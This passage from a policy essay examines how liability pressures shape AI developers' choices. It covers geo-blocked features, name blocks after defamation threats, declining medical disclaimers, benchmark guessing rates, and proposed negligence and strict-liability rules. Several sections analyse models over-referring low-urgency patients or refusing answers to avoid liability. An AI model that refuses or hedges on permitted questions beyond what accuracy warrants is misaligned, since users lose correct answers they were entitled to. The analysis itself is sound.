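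This fits the earlier prediction that a developer withdraws an answer when the expected legal bill exceeds what the answer earns, even if users value it far more. A correct summary of a liver test may be one such answer. But nobody has measured the value of the answers these companies removed, and some were false.

### How much was due to tort law?

Hood's case is the only one where the record ties a change directly to a tort claim, because he set a deadline and OpenAI agreed to his terms. Apple's suspension and Google's health removals followed news reports. Gemma's removal followed political pressure, though there was also a lawsuit. At Character.AI and OpenAI, lawsuits, regulators and reporters all pushed for the same protections for teenagers, and the public evidence isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

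Meta is a partly comparable case. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed them. Nolan reports that Meta later announced controls that would let parents block their children's chats with AI characters. These controls resemble OpenAI's, although the best-known pressure on Meta came from the press. That makes it more likely that OpenAI would have introduced similar controls even if Raine's parents hadn't sued, perhaps somewhat later.

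Separating the pressures may also understate the effect of lawsuits, since a lawsuit can create other kinds of pressure. Blackburn used Starbuck's lawsuit to question Google at a Senate hearing, and without it she might have had less reason to press the company about Gemma. Garcia's lawsuit gave reporters a detailed account of her son's conversations, and their coverage could also reach regulators. If Section 230 had blocked these cases at the start, some of the publicity and political attention might not have followed.

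News coverage and regulation also influence private lawsuits, because coverage helps lawyers find clients and a regulator's findings can supply evidence. To isolate the effect of tort law, researchers would need a legal change that affected private lawsuits and little else, like the 1994 law that ended most product liability suits over old aircraft. AI developers haven't yet experienced such a change. Until they do, researchers can use the dates of complaints and product changes to show that tort law may have contributed, but seldom to measure how much.

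## Do developers keep features out of some countries or states because of liability?

Tort law varies from place to place, while a developer usually offers much the same model everywhere. If a company blocks a feature only where the law is strict, the law is a more likely cause than weak demand or poor quality, which would have hurt the feature elsewhere too. But that law may not be tort law.

### When blocking one place pays

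Developers can easily block a feature in a particular place because they can estimate where users are from their internet address or phone. Google can turn off one of its photo features when it detects that a device is in a restricted state, according to 9to5Google. Some people will get around a block by hiding their location, but most probably won't.

A developer gains from blocking its product in a place if the expected legal costs there exceed the revenue and no modified version would earn a profit. Suppose an answer earns $0.08, as before, and in two strict countries an unchecked answer costs $0.12 on average in damages and legal fees. A local version that checks its answers would cut the combined cost of checking and claims to $0.03 per answer. But it would cost $5 million a year to maintain, because somebody has to find local sources, test the system in the local language and follow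 the local courts.

| Country | Answers per year | Profit from the unchanged product | Profit from the local version | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 million | −$0.4 million | −$4.5 million | Blocks the country |
| Large | 1 billion | −$40 million | $45 million | Offers the local version |

The large country gets a modified product because the developer can spread the $5 million over a hundred times as many answers. The local version breaks even at 100 million answers a year.

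The feature's own income in a place has to justify making a local version, so a minor free feature may not get one even in a large, rich country.

Geo-restriction also protects a developer less against defamation claims than against claims by injured users. If the developer blocks users in the roofer's state, a customer in a neighboring state can still read the false summary and cancel a contract, and the roofer might still be able to sue at home. By contrast, a patient in a blocked state gets no medical advice from the system to rely on.

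### CNN's Facebook pages in Australia

The clearest example of a company leaving a place because of tort law comes from online news. Dylan Voller sued several Australian news outlets over comments that the public had left on their Facebook pages in 2016. In September 2021 Australia's High Court held, five to two, that the outlets were publishers of those comments, as the law firm Allens (2021) explains. Voller still had to prove that the comments defamed him, as the trade magazine B&T notes.

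CNN blocked Australians from its Facebook pages before the month was over, even though it wasn't a defendant. Reuters' *CNN denies Australians access to its Facebook pages, cites defamation risk* (2021) reports that CNN first asked Facebook to help it disable comments in Australia, and left after Facebook refused. Australians were only a small part of CNN's audience, so it lost little by leaving. The New Daily (2021) reported that lawyers expected the same from other global outlets that could easily do without Australian readers on Facebook.

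The Guardian's Australian edition couldn't give up Australian readers so easily. Its audience editor planned to close comments on controversial stories and stop posting on Facebook about politicians, Indigenous issues and court decisions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The same ruling led one outlet to leave and another to stay with a reduced product, as one would expect from the example of the two countries. Readers lost something in both cases, since the Guardian's plan would also have kept accurate stories off Facebook.

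The outlets hadn't written the comments and couldn't make the people who did more truthful. An AI developer has more control over its system's answers than the outlets had over the comments. When Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in Australia, the company could block his name rather than leave the country.

### The laws behind AI restrictions

The best-known national block of an AI system began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. Nobody was claiming damages, but the authority complained that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, which European privacy law treats as a misuse of their data. OpenAI said that it couldn't yet correct such errors and offered to delete the information instead. It also explained its use of data more fully,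 let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. When ChatGPT returned to Italy, it had better privacy protections but was probably no more accurate.

Competition and privacy law explain the best-known delays in the European Union. In June 2024, Apple held back its new AI features there, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta also postponed its AI assistant in June 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. It launched a limited version in March 2025.

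The reason for a delay isn't always public. AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search, was still unavailable in Germany in August 2025. PPC Land reported the delay without naming a law that might explain it, and Google launched the feature there that October. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers only products sold from December 9, 2026, so it is unlikely to have caused any of these delays.

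In Illinois, a statute made a company withdraw. Since August 2025, the state has banned companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to AEI, a think tank. A state department enforces the ban through civil penalties after an administrative hearing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It can fine a company up to $10,000 even if no patient has been harmed or has sued.

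*People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes how two companies responded to the Illinois law. Ash, an app marketed as AI therapy, blocked users in the state and urged them to complain to their legislators. Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed because it found the law unclear, but its website changed the panda's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Dropping the word "therapy" would have done more harm to Ash's brand, which was built on it.

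A more accurate chatbot would not have solved Ash's problem. Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist whose laboratory developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, told Shastri that Illinois offered no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective. In a randomized trial, people who used Therabot for eight weeks had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who didn't. Staff monitored every conversation, so the result is weak evidence about Ash. But it suggests that a ban could keep out useful products along with dangerous ones. The Illinois law also doesn't cover general chatbots like ChatGPT, so people who lose access to a therapy app may turn to a chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy.

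A company can't always tell which states to avoid. Texas and Pennsylvania have acted against therapy chatbots under existing consumer protection and medical licensing laws, according to Quartz (2026). A developer that blocked only the states with AI therapy statutes would not have blocked either one.

### Face recognition and damages claims

The AI restrictions most closely tied to damages claims involve face recognition. Google's Ask Photos lets people search or edit their photos by describing what they want. Google confirmed that the editing feature was unavailable in Texas and Illinois but gave no reason, according to Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*. Engadget considered two earlier privacy settlements the most likely explanation.

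Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue a company that collects their face data without consent and recover at least $1,000 per violation without proving financial loss. In 2022, Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action under the law over Google Photos. In Texas, the attorney general sues instead, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, according to Axios' *Texas sues Google over biometric data collection* (2022). Google settled with Texas for $1.375 billion, which also covered other privacy claims, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025).

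Texas is a large market, with more people than Australia, but Google kept only some photo features out of it and offered everything else there. Those features probably earn little by themselves. Google also said it was working on making Ask Photos available to more users.

Amazon made a similar choice with its Ring doorbell cameras, keeping a feature that recognizes familiar faces out of Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. EFF, a digital rights group that has criticized the feature, took this as a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny in the two states. Biometric Update points out that courts in both have already held that large technology companies can be liable for scanning faces without permission. When asked whether Amazon would also hold the feature back in Washington State, Europe and other places with consent rules, Ring (2025) replied that it expected customers to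 follow the law and showed them a reminder in the app. Where Amazon thought the risk acceptable, it apparently preferred to warn customers and leave compliance to them.

These cases suggest that the prospect of large, predictable payments can keep an AI feature out of a state. They don't show how a developer would respond to claims over false answers. A company that scans faces without consent may owe money for every face, even if the scans are accurate, while most false answers never lead to a claim. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI developer leaving a country or state because of damages for false answers.

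### How far the Munich order reaches

Google asked the Munich court, LG München I, to limit its order to Germany. If the court had agreed, Google could have complied by filtering the disputed claims only for users in Germany, and people in Austria might still have seen them. The court refused, reasoning that EU rules gave it jurisdiction over the cross-border dispute and require other member states to recognize its judgments.

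This reasoning supports an order covering the EU, but it doesn't obviously support a worldwide one. American courts would probably not enforce the order if Google ignored it in the United States, because a 2010 federal statute bars them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. A German court could still fine Google, which has a lot of business at stake in Germany.

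The order is much narrower in subject than in geography. It bans particular claims about two publishers and leaves Google free to show AI Overviews, including new ones about the same companies. By the time of the judgment, searches for the publisher and the word "scam" were producing different summaries, with an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. On this point, Google's system had become more informative, because the warning corrected the original mistake instead of just deleting it. The complaint didn't necessarily cause the change, which may have resulted from the revision Google described to the court.

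Google has given no sign that it plans to withdraw AI Overviews from Germany. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews work. According to Halm's *Der Google-Hammer*, a social media rumor that Google was abolishing the feature was false. An unannounced reduction would be harder to notice. Before the ruling, SISTRIX's *AI Overviews in Germany* analyzed more than 100 million search terms and found AI Overviews for about 20% of them. If that share fell sharply in Germany after May 2026 but not in comparable countries, that would suggest Google had responded to the ruling by withdrawing summaries.

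Withdrawal from Germany would be surprising at this stage because the market is large, the ruling is not final, and Google can comply by fixing two companies' results. If German courts started awarding large damages and requiring Google to check every summary in advance, Google would have more reason to consider a reduced German version.

### When one strict place changes the product everywhere

A strict law can also change products sold outside the place that passed it. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. A company that has to build a compliant version for a large market may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two.

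Suppose checking an answer costs one cent, and one country's liability rules are strict enough to make checking worthwhile there. Checking earns the developer nothing in other countries, but running two versions would cost $20 million a year. If the developer gives 1 billion answers a year in other countries, checking them all costs $10 million, so it checks answers everywhere. If it gives 3 billion, checking costs $30 million, so it keeps two versions. The strict country's rules are therefore less likely to change what users elsewhere get when the developer gives many answers there, or when software makes it cheap to treat users differently by location.

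AI companies have made some changes everywhere and limited others to certain places. OpenAI's response to Hood's Australian legal threat also stopped American users from asking about him. When OpenAI was negotiating ChatGPT's return to Italy, it let users everywhere turn off their chat history, but it offered the form for objecting to training only in Europe. Earkick seems to have changed its website's description for everyone, not just for visitors from Illinois. Google and Amazon kept their face recognition features running in most of the United States.

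None of these worldwide changes made the answers more accurate. A developer could make answers more accurate worldwide by improving the model itself, because it would normally use the same trained model in every country, whereas it can switch a search check or a refusal on and off by location. Strict laws in a large market might then lead to better answers elsewhere, even as small markets with strict laws lost features. No developer has yet published evidence that a lawsuit in one country reduced its error rate in another.

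## Have AI answers become more accurate or more hedged?

Outsiders rarely learn why a developer changed its system, but they can ask older and newer models the same questions and compare the answers. If liability strongly influences developers, the answers should have changed since 2023, when Hood threatened to sue OpenAI and Walters did sue. Disclaimers are easy to add and helped OpenAI win Walters's case, so they should have become more common, especially in medicine, where a wrong answer can kill someone. Systems should also decline more questions where their answers would be uncertain. Where good checks are available, systems should make fewer errors without giving fewer correct answers.

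### Medical disclaimers almost disappeared

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found evidence against the prediction about disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. In early 2025 they asked 17 language models, released between 2022 and 2025, 500 common patient questions three times each. The questions covered symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also asked models that can process images to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs.

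The share of text answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. Two of the four 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, produced no disclaimers.

The decline is probably real, but less smooth than these averages suggest. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. For images, the study reports a drop from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match the study's own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. So disclaimers on images seem to have fallen by about half.

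Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't replace one, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count a recommendation to see a doctor.

The subjects where disclaimers were common don't match the legal risk very well either. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication, where a mistake can also do serious harm. This looks more like caution about sensitive conversations than an estimate of likely legal claims.

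Liability could still have had some influence, because models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, and a developer whose system makes fewer mistakes has fewer claims to fear. But newer models may have read images better and also given fewer disclaimers without one causing the other.

The other reason is that a developer can put its warnings outside the answers. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through their APIs, so their results leave out any warnings that a consumer app shows around an answer. When Riehl asked ChatGPT about the lawsuit, a line below the text box warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", and OpenAI had given similar warnings at login and in its terms of use. A permanent notice applies to every answer without interrupting it. If courts accept it, a developer can drop the disclaimers inside the answers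 and lose little legal protection.

### Most answers still recommend a doctor

A broader definition of hedging gives almost the opposite result. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) covers 227 real questions that patients had sent to online medical services about undiagnosed symptoms, before seeing anyone in person. A physician and a psychologist rated 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025 the researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, which produced 908 answers.

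They then rated the strongest caution in each answer on a five-point scale:

1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor".
3. Advice to see a professional if the symptoms continue or get worse.
4. Advice to see a professional.
5. Advice to do so urgently.

About 97% of the answers reached at least the third level. The share at the fourth or fifth level was 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3, 88% for GPT-4o and 74% for DeepSeek V3. All four models gave stronger advice when the case was more urgent. GPT-4o rated the answers and might have favored its own style. On a sample of 240 answers, however, its ratings matched those of two physicians nearly as closely as the physicians' ratings matched each other.

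Grok 3 never produced a disclaimer in the study by Sharma and colleagues, yet nearly nine in ten of its answers in this one included a clear referral. The questions differed, but much of the gap comes from the studies' definitions, so "AI has stopped hedging" would be a poor summary of the evidence. A referral may also be more useful to a patient than a statement that the system isn't a doctor.

Some of the referrals look excessive. The counts that Reis reports imply that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 each unconditionally advised at least 51 of the 77 low-urgency patients, meaning those for whom online advice was enough at first, to see a professional. This resembles defensive medicine, and the developer doesn't pay for the unnecessary appointments. But a cautious friend with no fear of a lawsuit might give the same advice.

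Reis thinks the frequency of these warnings suggests that developers know about their legal risk. That's plausible, but the study covers a single day, so it can't show whether referrals became more common as lawsuits increased. Neither study measured whether the medical advice in the text answers was correct.

### What OpenAI's policy change did

After OpenAI updated its usage policies on October 29, 2025, many people on social media believed a rumor that the company had stopped ChatGPT from giving legal or medical advice. The new wording barred people from using OpenAI's services to provide tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

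OpenAI's rule change was mostly a reorganization that combined separate rules for different products into one list. An earlier version had already barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health AI, wrote that ChatGPT's behavior hadn't changed and that it would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

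The rule governs what customers may do with the system, so it didn't make ChatGPT refuse anything. If a clinic used ChatGPT to treat patients without a physician's involvement, OpenAI could argue in court that the clinic had broken its terms. That would help shift liability from OpenAI to the clinic, but the patient would receive the same answer as before. The rule is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI withdrew a feature, although it could easily be mistaken for a withdrawal.

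### How often models guess

Refusals are easier to study with factual questions, because a tester can mark the answers right or wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as health, law and business. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

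Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it didn't give a right one, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

The rates for Google's models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last three columns convert these rates into results per 100 questions.

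| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Not attempted or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 65 to 70 (assumed) | 18 to 21 | 12 to 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | About 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The figure of 65 for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is an assumption based on its rank of second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

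The models that guess least also give the fewest correct answers. The best model depends on how heavily errors are penalized, as in the earlier abstention rule. If the penalty for a false answer is nine times the value of a correct one, Gemini 4 Argon scores 29, Gemini 4 Carbon 16 and Claude Opus 5.5 about −90. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty is less than about 0.6 times the value of a correct answer. Gemini 4 Argon is the best of the three if the penalty is more than about four times that value.

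The benchmark measures what a model can recall, so it is weak evidence of the accuracy of a product that looks up sources first, like AI Overviews. Google had also released the two Gemini models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published these results, so most people searching the web that month weren't getting answers from either one.

### What the spread suggests about liability

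The three companies sell to many of the same customers and face much the same tort law, yet one model guesses about 15 times as often as another. The law therefore can't be the only thing that determines how often a model guesses. It could still have lowered the rate for all three, but comparing the companies wouldn't reveal an effect that was equal for all of them.

Google may have had more reason than Anthropic to discourage guessing, because it has faced claims from Starbuck, Wolf River, Keene and the Munich publishers. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro after Wolf River and Starbuck had sued, and on the original version of the benchmark that model guessed on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. The later drop could be a delayed response to the lawsuits, since new models take time to develop, but it could equally result from a better training method.

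Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate also changed abruptly, falling from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly on that version of the test. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, correct answers rose from 59 to 63 and wrong ones fell from about 38 to 19.

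This was an improvement for users, who got more correct answers and half as many false ones. But the number of questions that the model declined or answered only in part rose by about 15, while correct answers rose by 4. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came from an increase in declined and partial answers rather than in correct ones.

The gain didn't continue into the next major release. On the updated test, the guessing rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model came out about a month after the eight states sued OpenAI. That was probably too soon for the suits to affect its training, so the increase isn't good evidence that liability fails to reduce guessing. It does show that comparing any two dates could be misleading.

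### Signs of spending on accuracy

When Walters sued, OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe its work on accuracy. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites an expert, Jules White, who reported that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce hallucination by training on enormous amounts of text and then adjusting the model with human feedback.

Both methods also make a chatbot more useful, with or without a lawsuit. White thought it technically infeasible to monitor the accuracy of answers as the model generated them, and warned that trying would undercut the product's main benefit, speed. The brief is good evidence that OpenAI worked on accuracy, but not that fear of damages made it do more.

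OpenAI argued that the standard of care depends largely on industry custom, and that no company had eliminated such mistakes. A developer that believes this has a reason to prevent mistakes as well as its rivals do, but little reason to do better.

The 2026 figures could make that defense harder. A plaintiff could ask why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses much more often than Google's models. OpenAI could answer that its model also gets more questions right, and a jury would have to decide which mattered more.

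Developers also publish their own accuracy tests in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, but these are less useful than they could be. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave the model's highest score from any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized the system card for not always properly explaining how OpenAI had run its evaluations, which included an internal hallucination benchmark. They considered rerunning tests under different conditions good for marketing.

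Google's statement after the Munich ruling that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews is even vaguer. Google also said that the vast majority of the summaries are accurate, but that would be true with an error rate of either 1% or 10%, so readers can't tell from it whether the feature has improved since the publishers complained.

### Competition, customers and reputation

Developers have a more immediate reason to discourage guessing, because a widely followed ranking now rewards models for not guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), and not guessing counts for 5%.

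The way the index treats guessing may have decided first place in October 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Guessing on 11% instead of 50% raised Gemini's score by about two points, while its lower accuracy reduced it by about 0.7. If the index had ignored guessing, Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have stayed ahead. Google received its reward the same day as the test results, whereas a court might take years to award damages for a false answer.

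Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of scoring. But competition can also encourage guessing. The index gives accuracy twice the weight of not guessing, and developers advertise the questions their models can answer. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall despite its high guessing rate.

Customers have mixed preferences too. A law firm may prefer a system that reports when it can't find a case, because an invented citation could embarrass the firm in court. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash may find repeated warnings irritating and switch to a competitor. That could explain why disclaimers faded even as lawsuits increased. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that conversational fluency and user engagement may take priority over disclaimers in models.

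Reputation probably matters most for errors that make good news stories, like the glue-on-pizza answers, and least for a false statement about one roofer that no reporter sees.

On present evidence, competition explains the figures on guessing better than liability does. It accounts for sudden changes between releases and differences between companies that chose different balances of accuracy and restraint. Liability remains a plausible reason for permanent on-screen warnings and referrals to doctors, though the referrals could just as well come from ordinary medical caution.

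### How a study could separate the causes

A better test would be to ask AI systems the same questions before and after a change in the law. Suppose a state's highest court rules that developers must pay for false statements about private businesses if a simple source check would have caught them. Researchers could ask the consumer versions of several AI systems the same 1,000 questions before the ruling and every month after it, from both inside and outside the state.

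Half the questions would ask whether particular small businesses had been sued or fined. The other half would ask about equally obscure facts that could hardly harm anyone, such as the years in which small bridges opened. The possible causes would then lead to different patterns:

| Cause of the change | Errors about businesses in the state | Errors about businesses elsewhere | Errors about bridges |
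|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, with a local fix | Fall | No change | No change |
| Liability, with a worldwide fix | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Bad publicity about false accusations | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Competition on general accuracy tests | Fall | Fall | Fall |

A worldwide fix would look the same whether liability or publicity had caused it. To distinguish them, researchers could look for a ruling that bound developers but received little press coverage, or compare it with a scandal that led to no lawsuit. They could also ask each model the same questions through its developer's app and through the API. If only the app's answers became more cautious, the developer was probably worried about legal claims or headlines, since better training would improve the API's answers too.

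Researchers would have to count correct answers as well as errors, because errors also fall when a system refuses more questions. They would also have to record disclaimers and referrals separately, since the two medical studies reached very different results because they defined caution differently.

Discovery in a lawsuit could supply evidence that no outside test can. If Starbuck's case against Google reaches discovery, his lawyers could ask for employees' messages about the false statements, including any that show who proposed a fix and what it would have cost. But companies usually ask courts to keep such documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public saw any of them.

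## Which legal rules would favour accuracy over withdrawal?

Suppose a legislature wanted AI systems to make fewer false accusations against people like the roofer without answering fewer questions. It could change what courts treat as careless, who pays for the remaining errors, what a developer must do after a complaint, or what happens to the records of the developer's own tests. These changes would lower the cost of different responses, and some would make refusing to answer cheaper than checking the facts.

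### Negligence judged by the methods available

The effect of negligence law depends on what courts consider reasonable care. Volokh suggests treating this like a design defect claim, in which the plaintiff names a specific precaution that the developer left out. The main precaution proposed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* is a check that every quotation exists. Another is to have the system automatically recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. ChatGPT once generated a plagiarism allegation against a real law professor and retracted it when Volokh asked for details, so an automatic recheck might have caught the error before a user read it.

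Volokh would have the system stop using quotation marks if checking quotations is infeasible. This is closer to hedging, because the false claim remains and only looks less authoritative. If a court accepted either checking quotations or removing the quotation marks, the developer could choose the cheaper precaution.

This rule makes accuracy the cheapest way to keep a feature when a good check exists, as in the $0.08 example. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it lets courts consider benefits that the developer doesn't collect.

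The main weakness of negligence law here is its reliance on industry custom. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. This pushes careless developers to match their rivals, but not to do better.

Courts don't have to accept an industry's own standard, though. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tugboats carried reliable radios then, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A plaintiff could make the same argument about an inexpensive source check.

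Ramakrishnan suggests a statute under which a developer would owe extra damages or penalties after a catastrophe if it had skipped a safety precaution that a comparable developer was using and that might have prevented the harm. If legislators extended this to false answers, each developer would be judged against its most careful comparable competitor.

A system that seems more careful than its competitors may simply refuse to answer more often, as Gemini 4 Carbon does compared with GPT-6.2 Astra. A jury that saw only how often each system guesses would push every developer toward abstention. To favor accuracy, courts would also have to ask how many correct answers a precaution would prevent.

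Plaintiffs also need evidence of carelessness, which Walters lacked. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury without an expert witness if the model had clearly malfunctioned. This resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. Plainly invented medical information might count as a malfunction, but a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong would not. This distinction is useful because source checks are probably best at catching invented facts, and developers would have less reason to refuse hard questions if plausible mistakes didn't count as malfunctions.

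### Strict liability and the answers it might silence

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. It would similarly ask whether an AI developer had followed established practices, which may not be good enough.

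Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil's description of the law, because courts have sometimes accepted that merely selling a product can be negligent, as with a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The only ruling so far on false answers supports Weil's description, since the Georgia court refused to treat releasing ChatGPT as negligent in itself.

Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and acknowledges that nobody could bring a tort suit over the general spread of misinformation. But the same rule would make a developer pay for individual falsehoods that its checks missed, which would give it a reason to develop better methods than any court would have required.

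Strict liability would also give a developer a reason to make its model refuse questions. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for users. Strict liability could also lead developers to sell to businesses and avoid the consumer market, where more users have mental health problems.

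Weil replies that developers and their customers should be willing to continue as long as the benefits exceed the risks, with customers paying higher prices. This works when a law firm pays for a subscription, but not when the answer is free. Shavell's solution, which Weil has endorsed elsewhere, is to combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit the public.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision to give or withhold any particular answer. Under the earlier abstention rule, the confidence a system needs before answering depends only on what a correct answer earns and what a false one costs. A billion-dollar research grant changes neither, so the system refuses just as often. A subsidy paid for each correct answer, worth four times what the developer already earns from it, would lower a 90% threshold to about 64%, but somebody would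 have to verify billions of answers. A government could perhaps do this for a narrow subject such as drug interactions.

Strict liability therefore favours accuracy where errors are cheap to prevent, and otherwise favours abstention or withdrawal. Weil also concedes that developers might move to places with weaker rules, although they would still be liable for harm to people in stricter ones.

### A duty to act after a complaint

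Volokh also proposes a duty that begins when somebody complains. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares the developer to a reporter whose subject denies having a criminal conviction. A reporter who ignores the denial and publishes the claim may be acting with actual malice.

The developer would keep a list of claims that it knows to be false and check the system's answers against it before users see them. Taking reasonable steps to do this would be enough to protect the developer from liability for knowing falsehood. If the facts were genuinely in dispute, as when a credible source had made the accusation, Volokh is inclined not to require the developer to investigate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* extends the idea to medical falsehoods, such as an invented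 quotation from a reputable medical source.

Volokh admits that such a filter would sometimes block harmless answers and miss reworded versions of the false claim. Of the 1,000 monthly questions about the roofer, the system answers 990 correctly and 10 falsely. If the filter caught 8 of the false answers and wrongly blocked 20 of the correct ones, users would still get 970 correct answers and only 2 false ones. Blocking the roofer's name would leave them with no answers to any of these questions.

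Volokh's duty appears to allow both correction and withdrawal, so a developer will often choose whichever is easier to maintain. OpenAI blocked whole names after complaints, while Google usually fixed individual texts. The closest thing to a real correction is the warning against confusion that Google's summaries included after the Munich publishers complained.

A legislature could encourage correction by protecting only developers that removed the false claim and left their other answers alone. Courts would then have to decide how narrow a filter could reasonably be. This rule would still not help the first victim, who can't complain about a falsehood until somebody has seen it. Volokh's separate duty to check quotations applies before any complaint, so it gives developers more reason to improve accuracy in general.

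### Immunity, safe harbors and contracts

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* argues that an AI answer can be a valuable first step in a user's research, which may be the strongest argument for immunity. The roofer could reply that the two customers did no further research. Volokh also considers a narrower immunity that would keep negligence claims for physical injury and property damage but bar those for harm to reputation. Developers would then have less reason to keep their systems from naming people or to check what those systems generate about them.

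The policy writer Dean Ball thinks the industry takes a risk by relying on the current situation, because judges could extend liability without any new law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* sets out several alternatives, including a safe harbor that would protect companies from liability if they follow published best practices. A startup with a different approach could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. The effect on accuracy would depend almost entirely on which practices were listed. Developers would adopt disclaimers and topic filters if a standards body listed those, but would have to spend money on accuracy if it required tested source checks.

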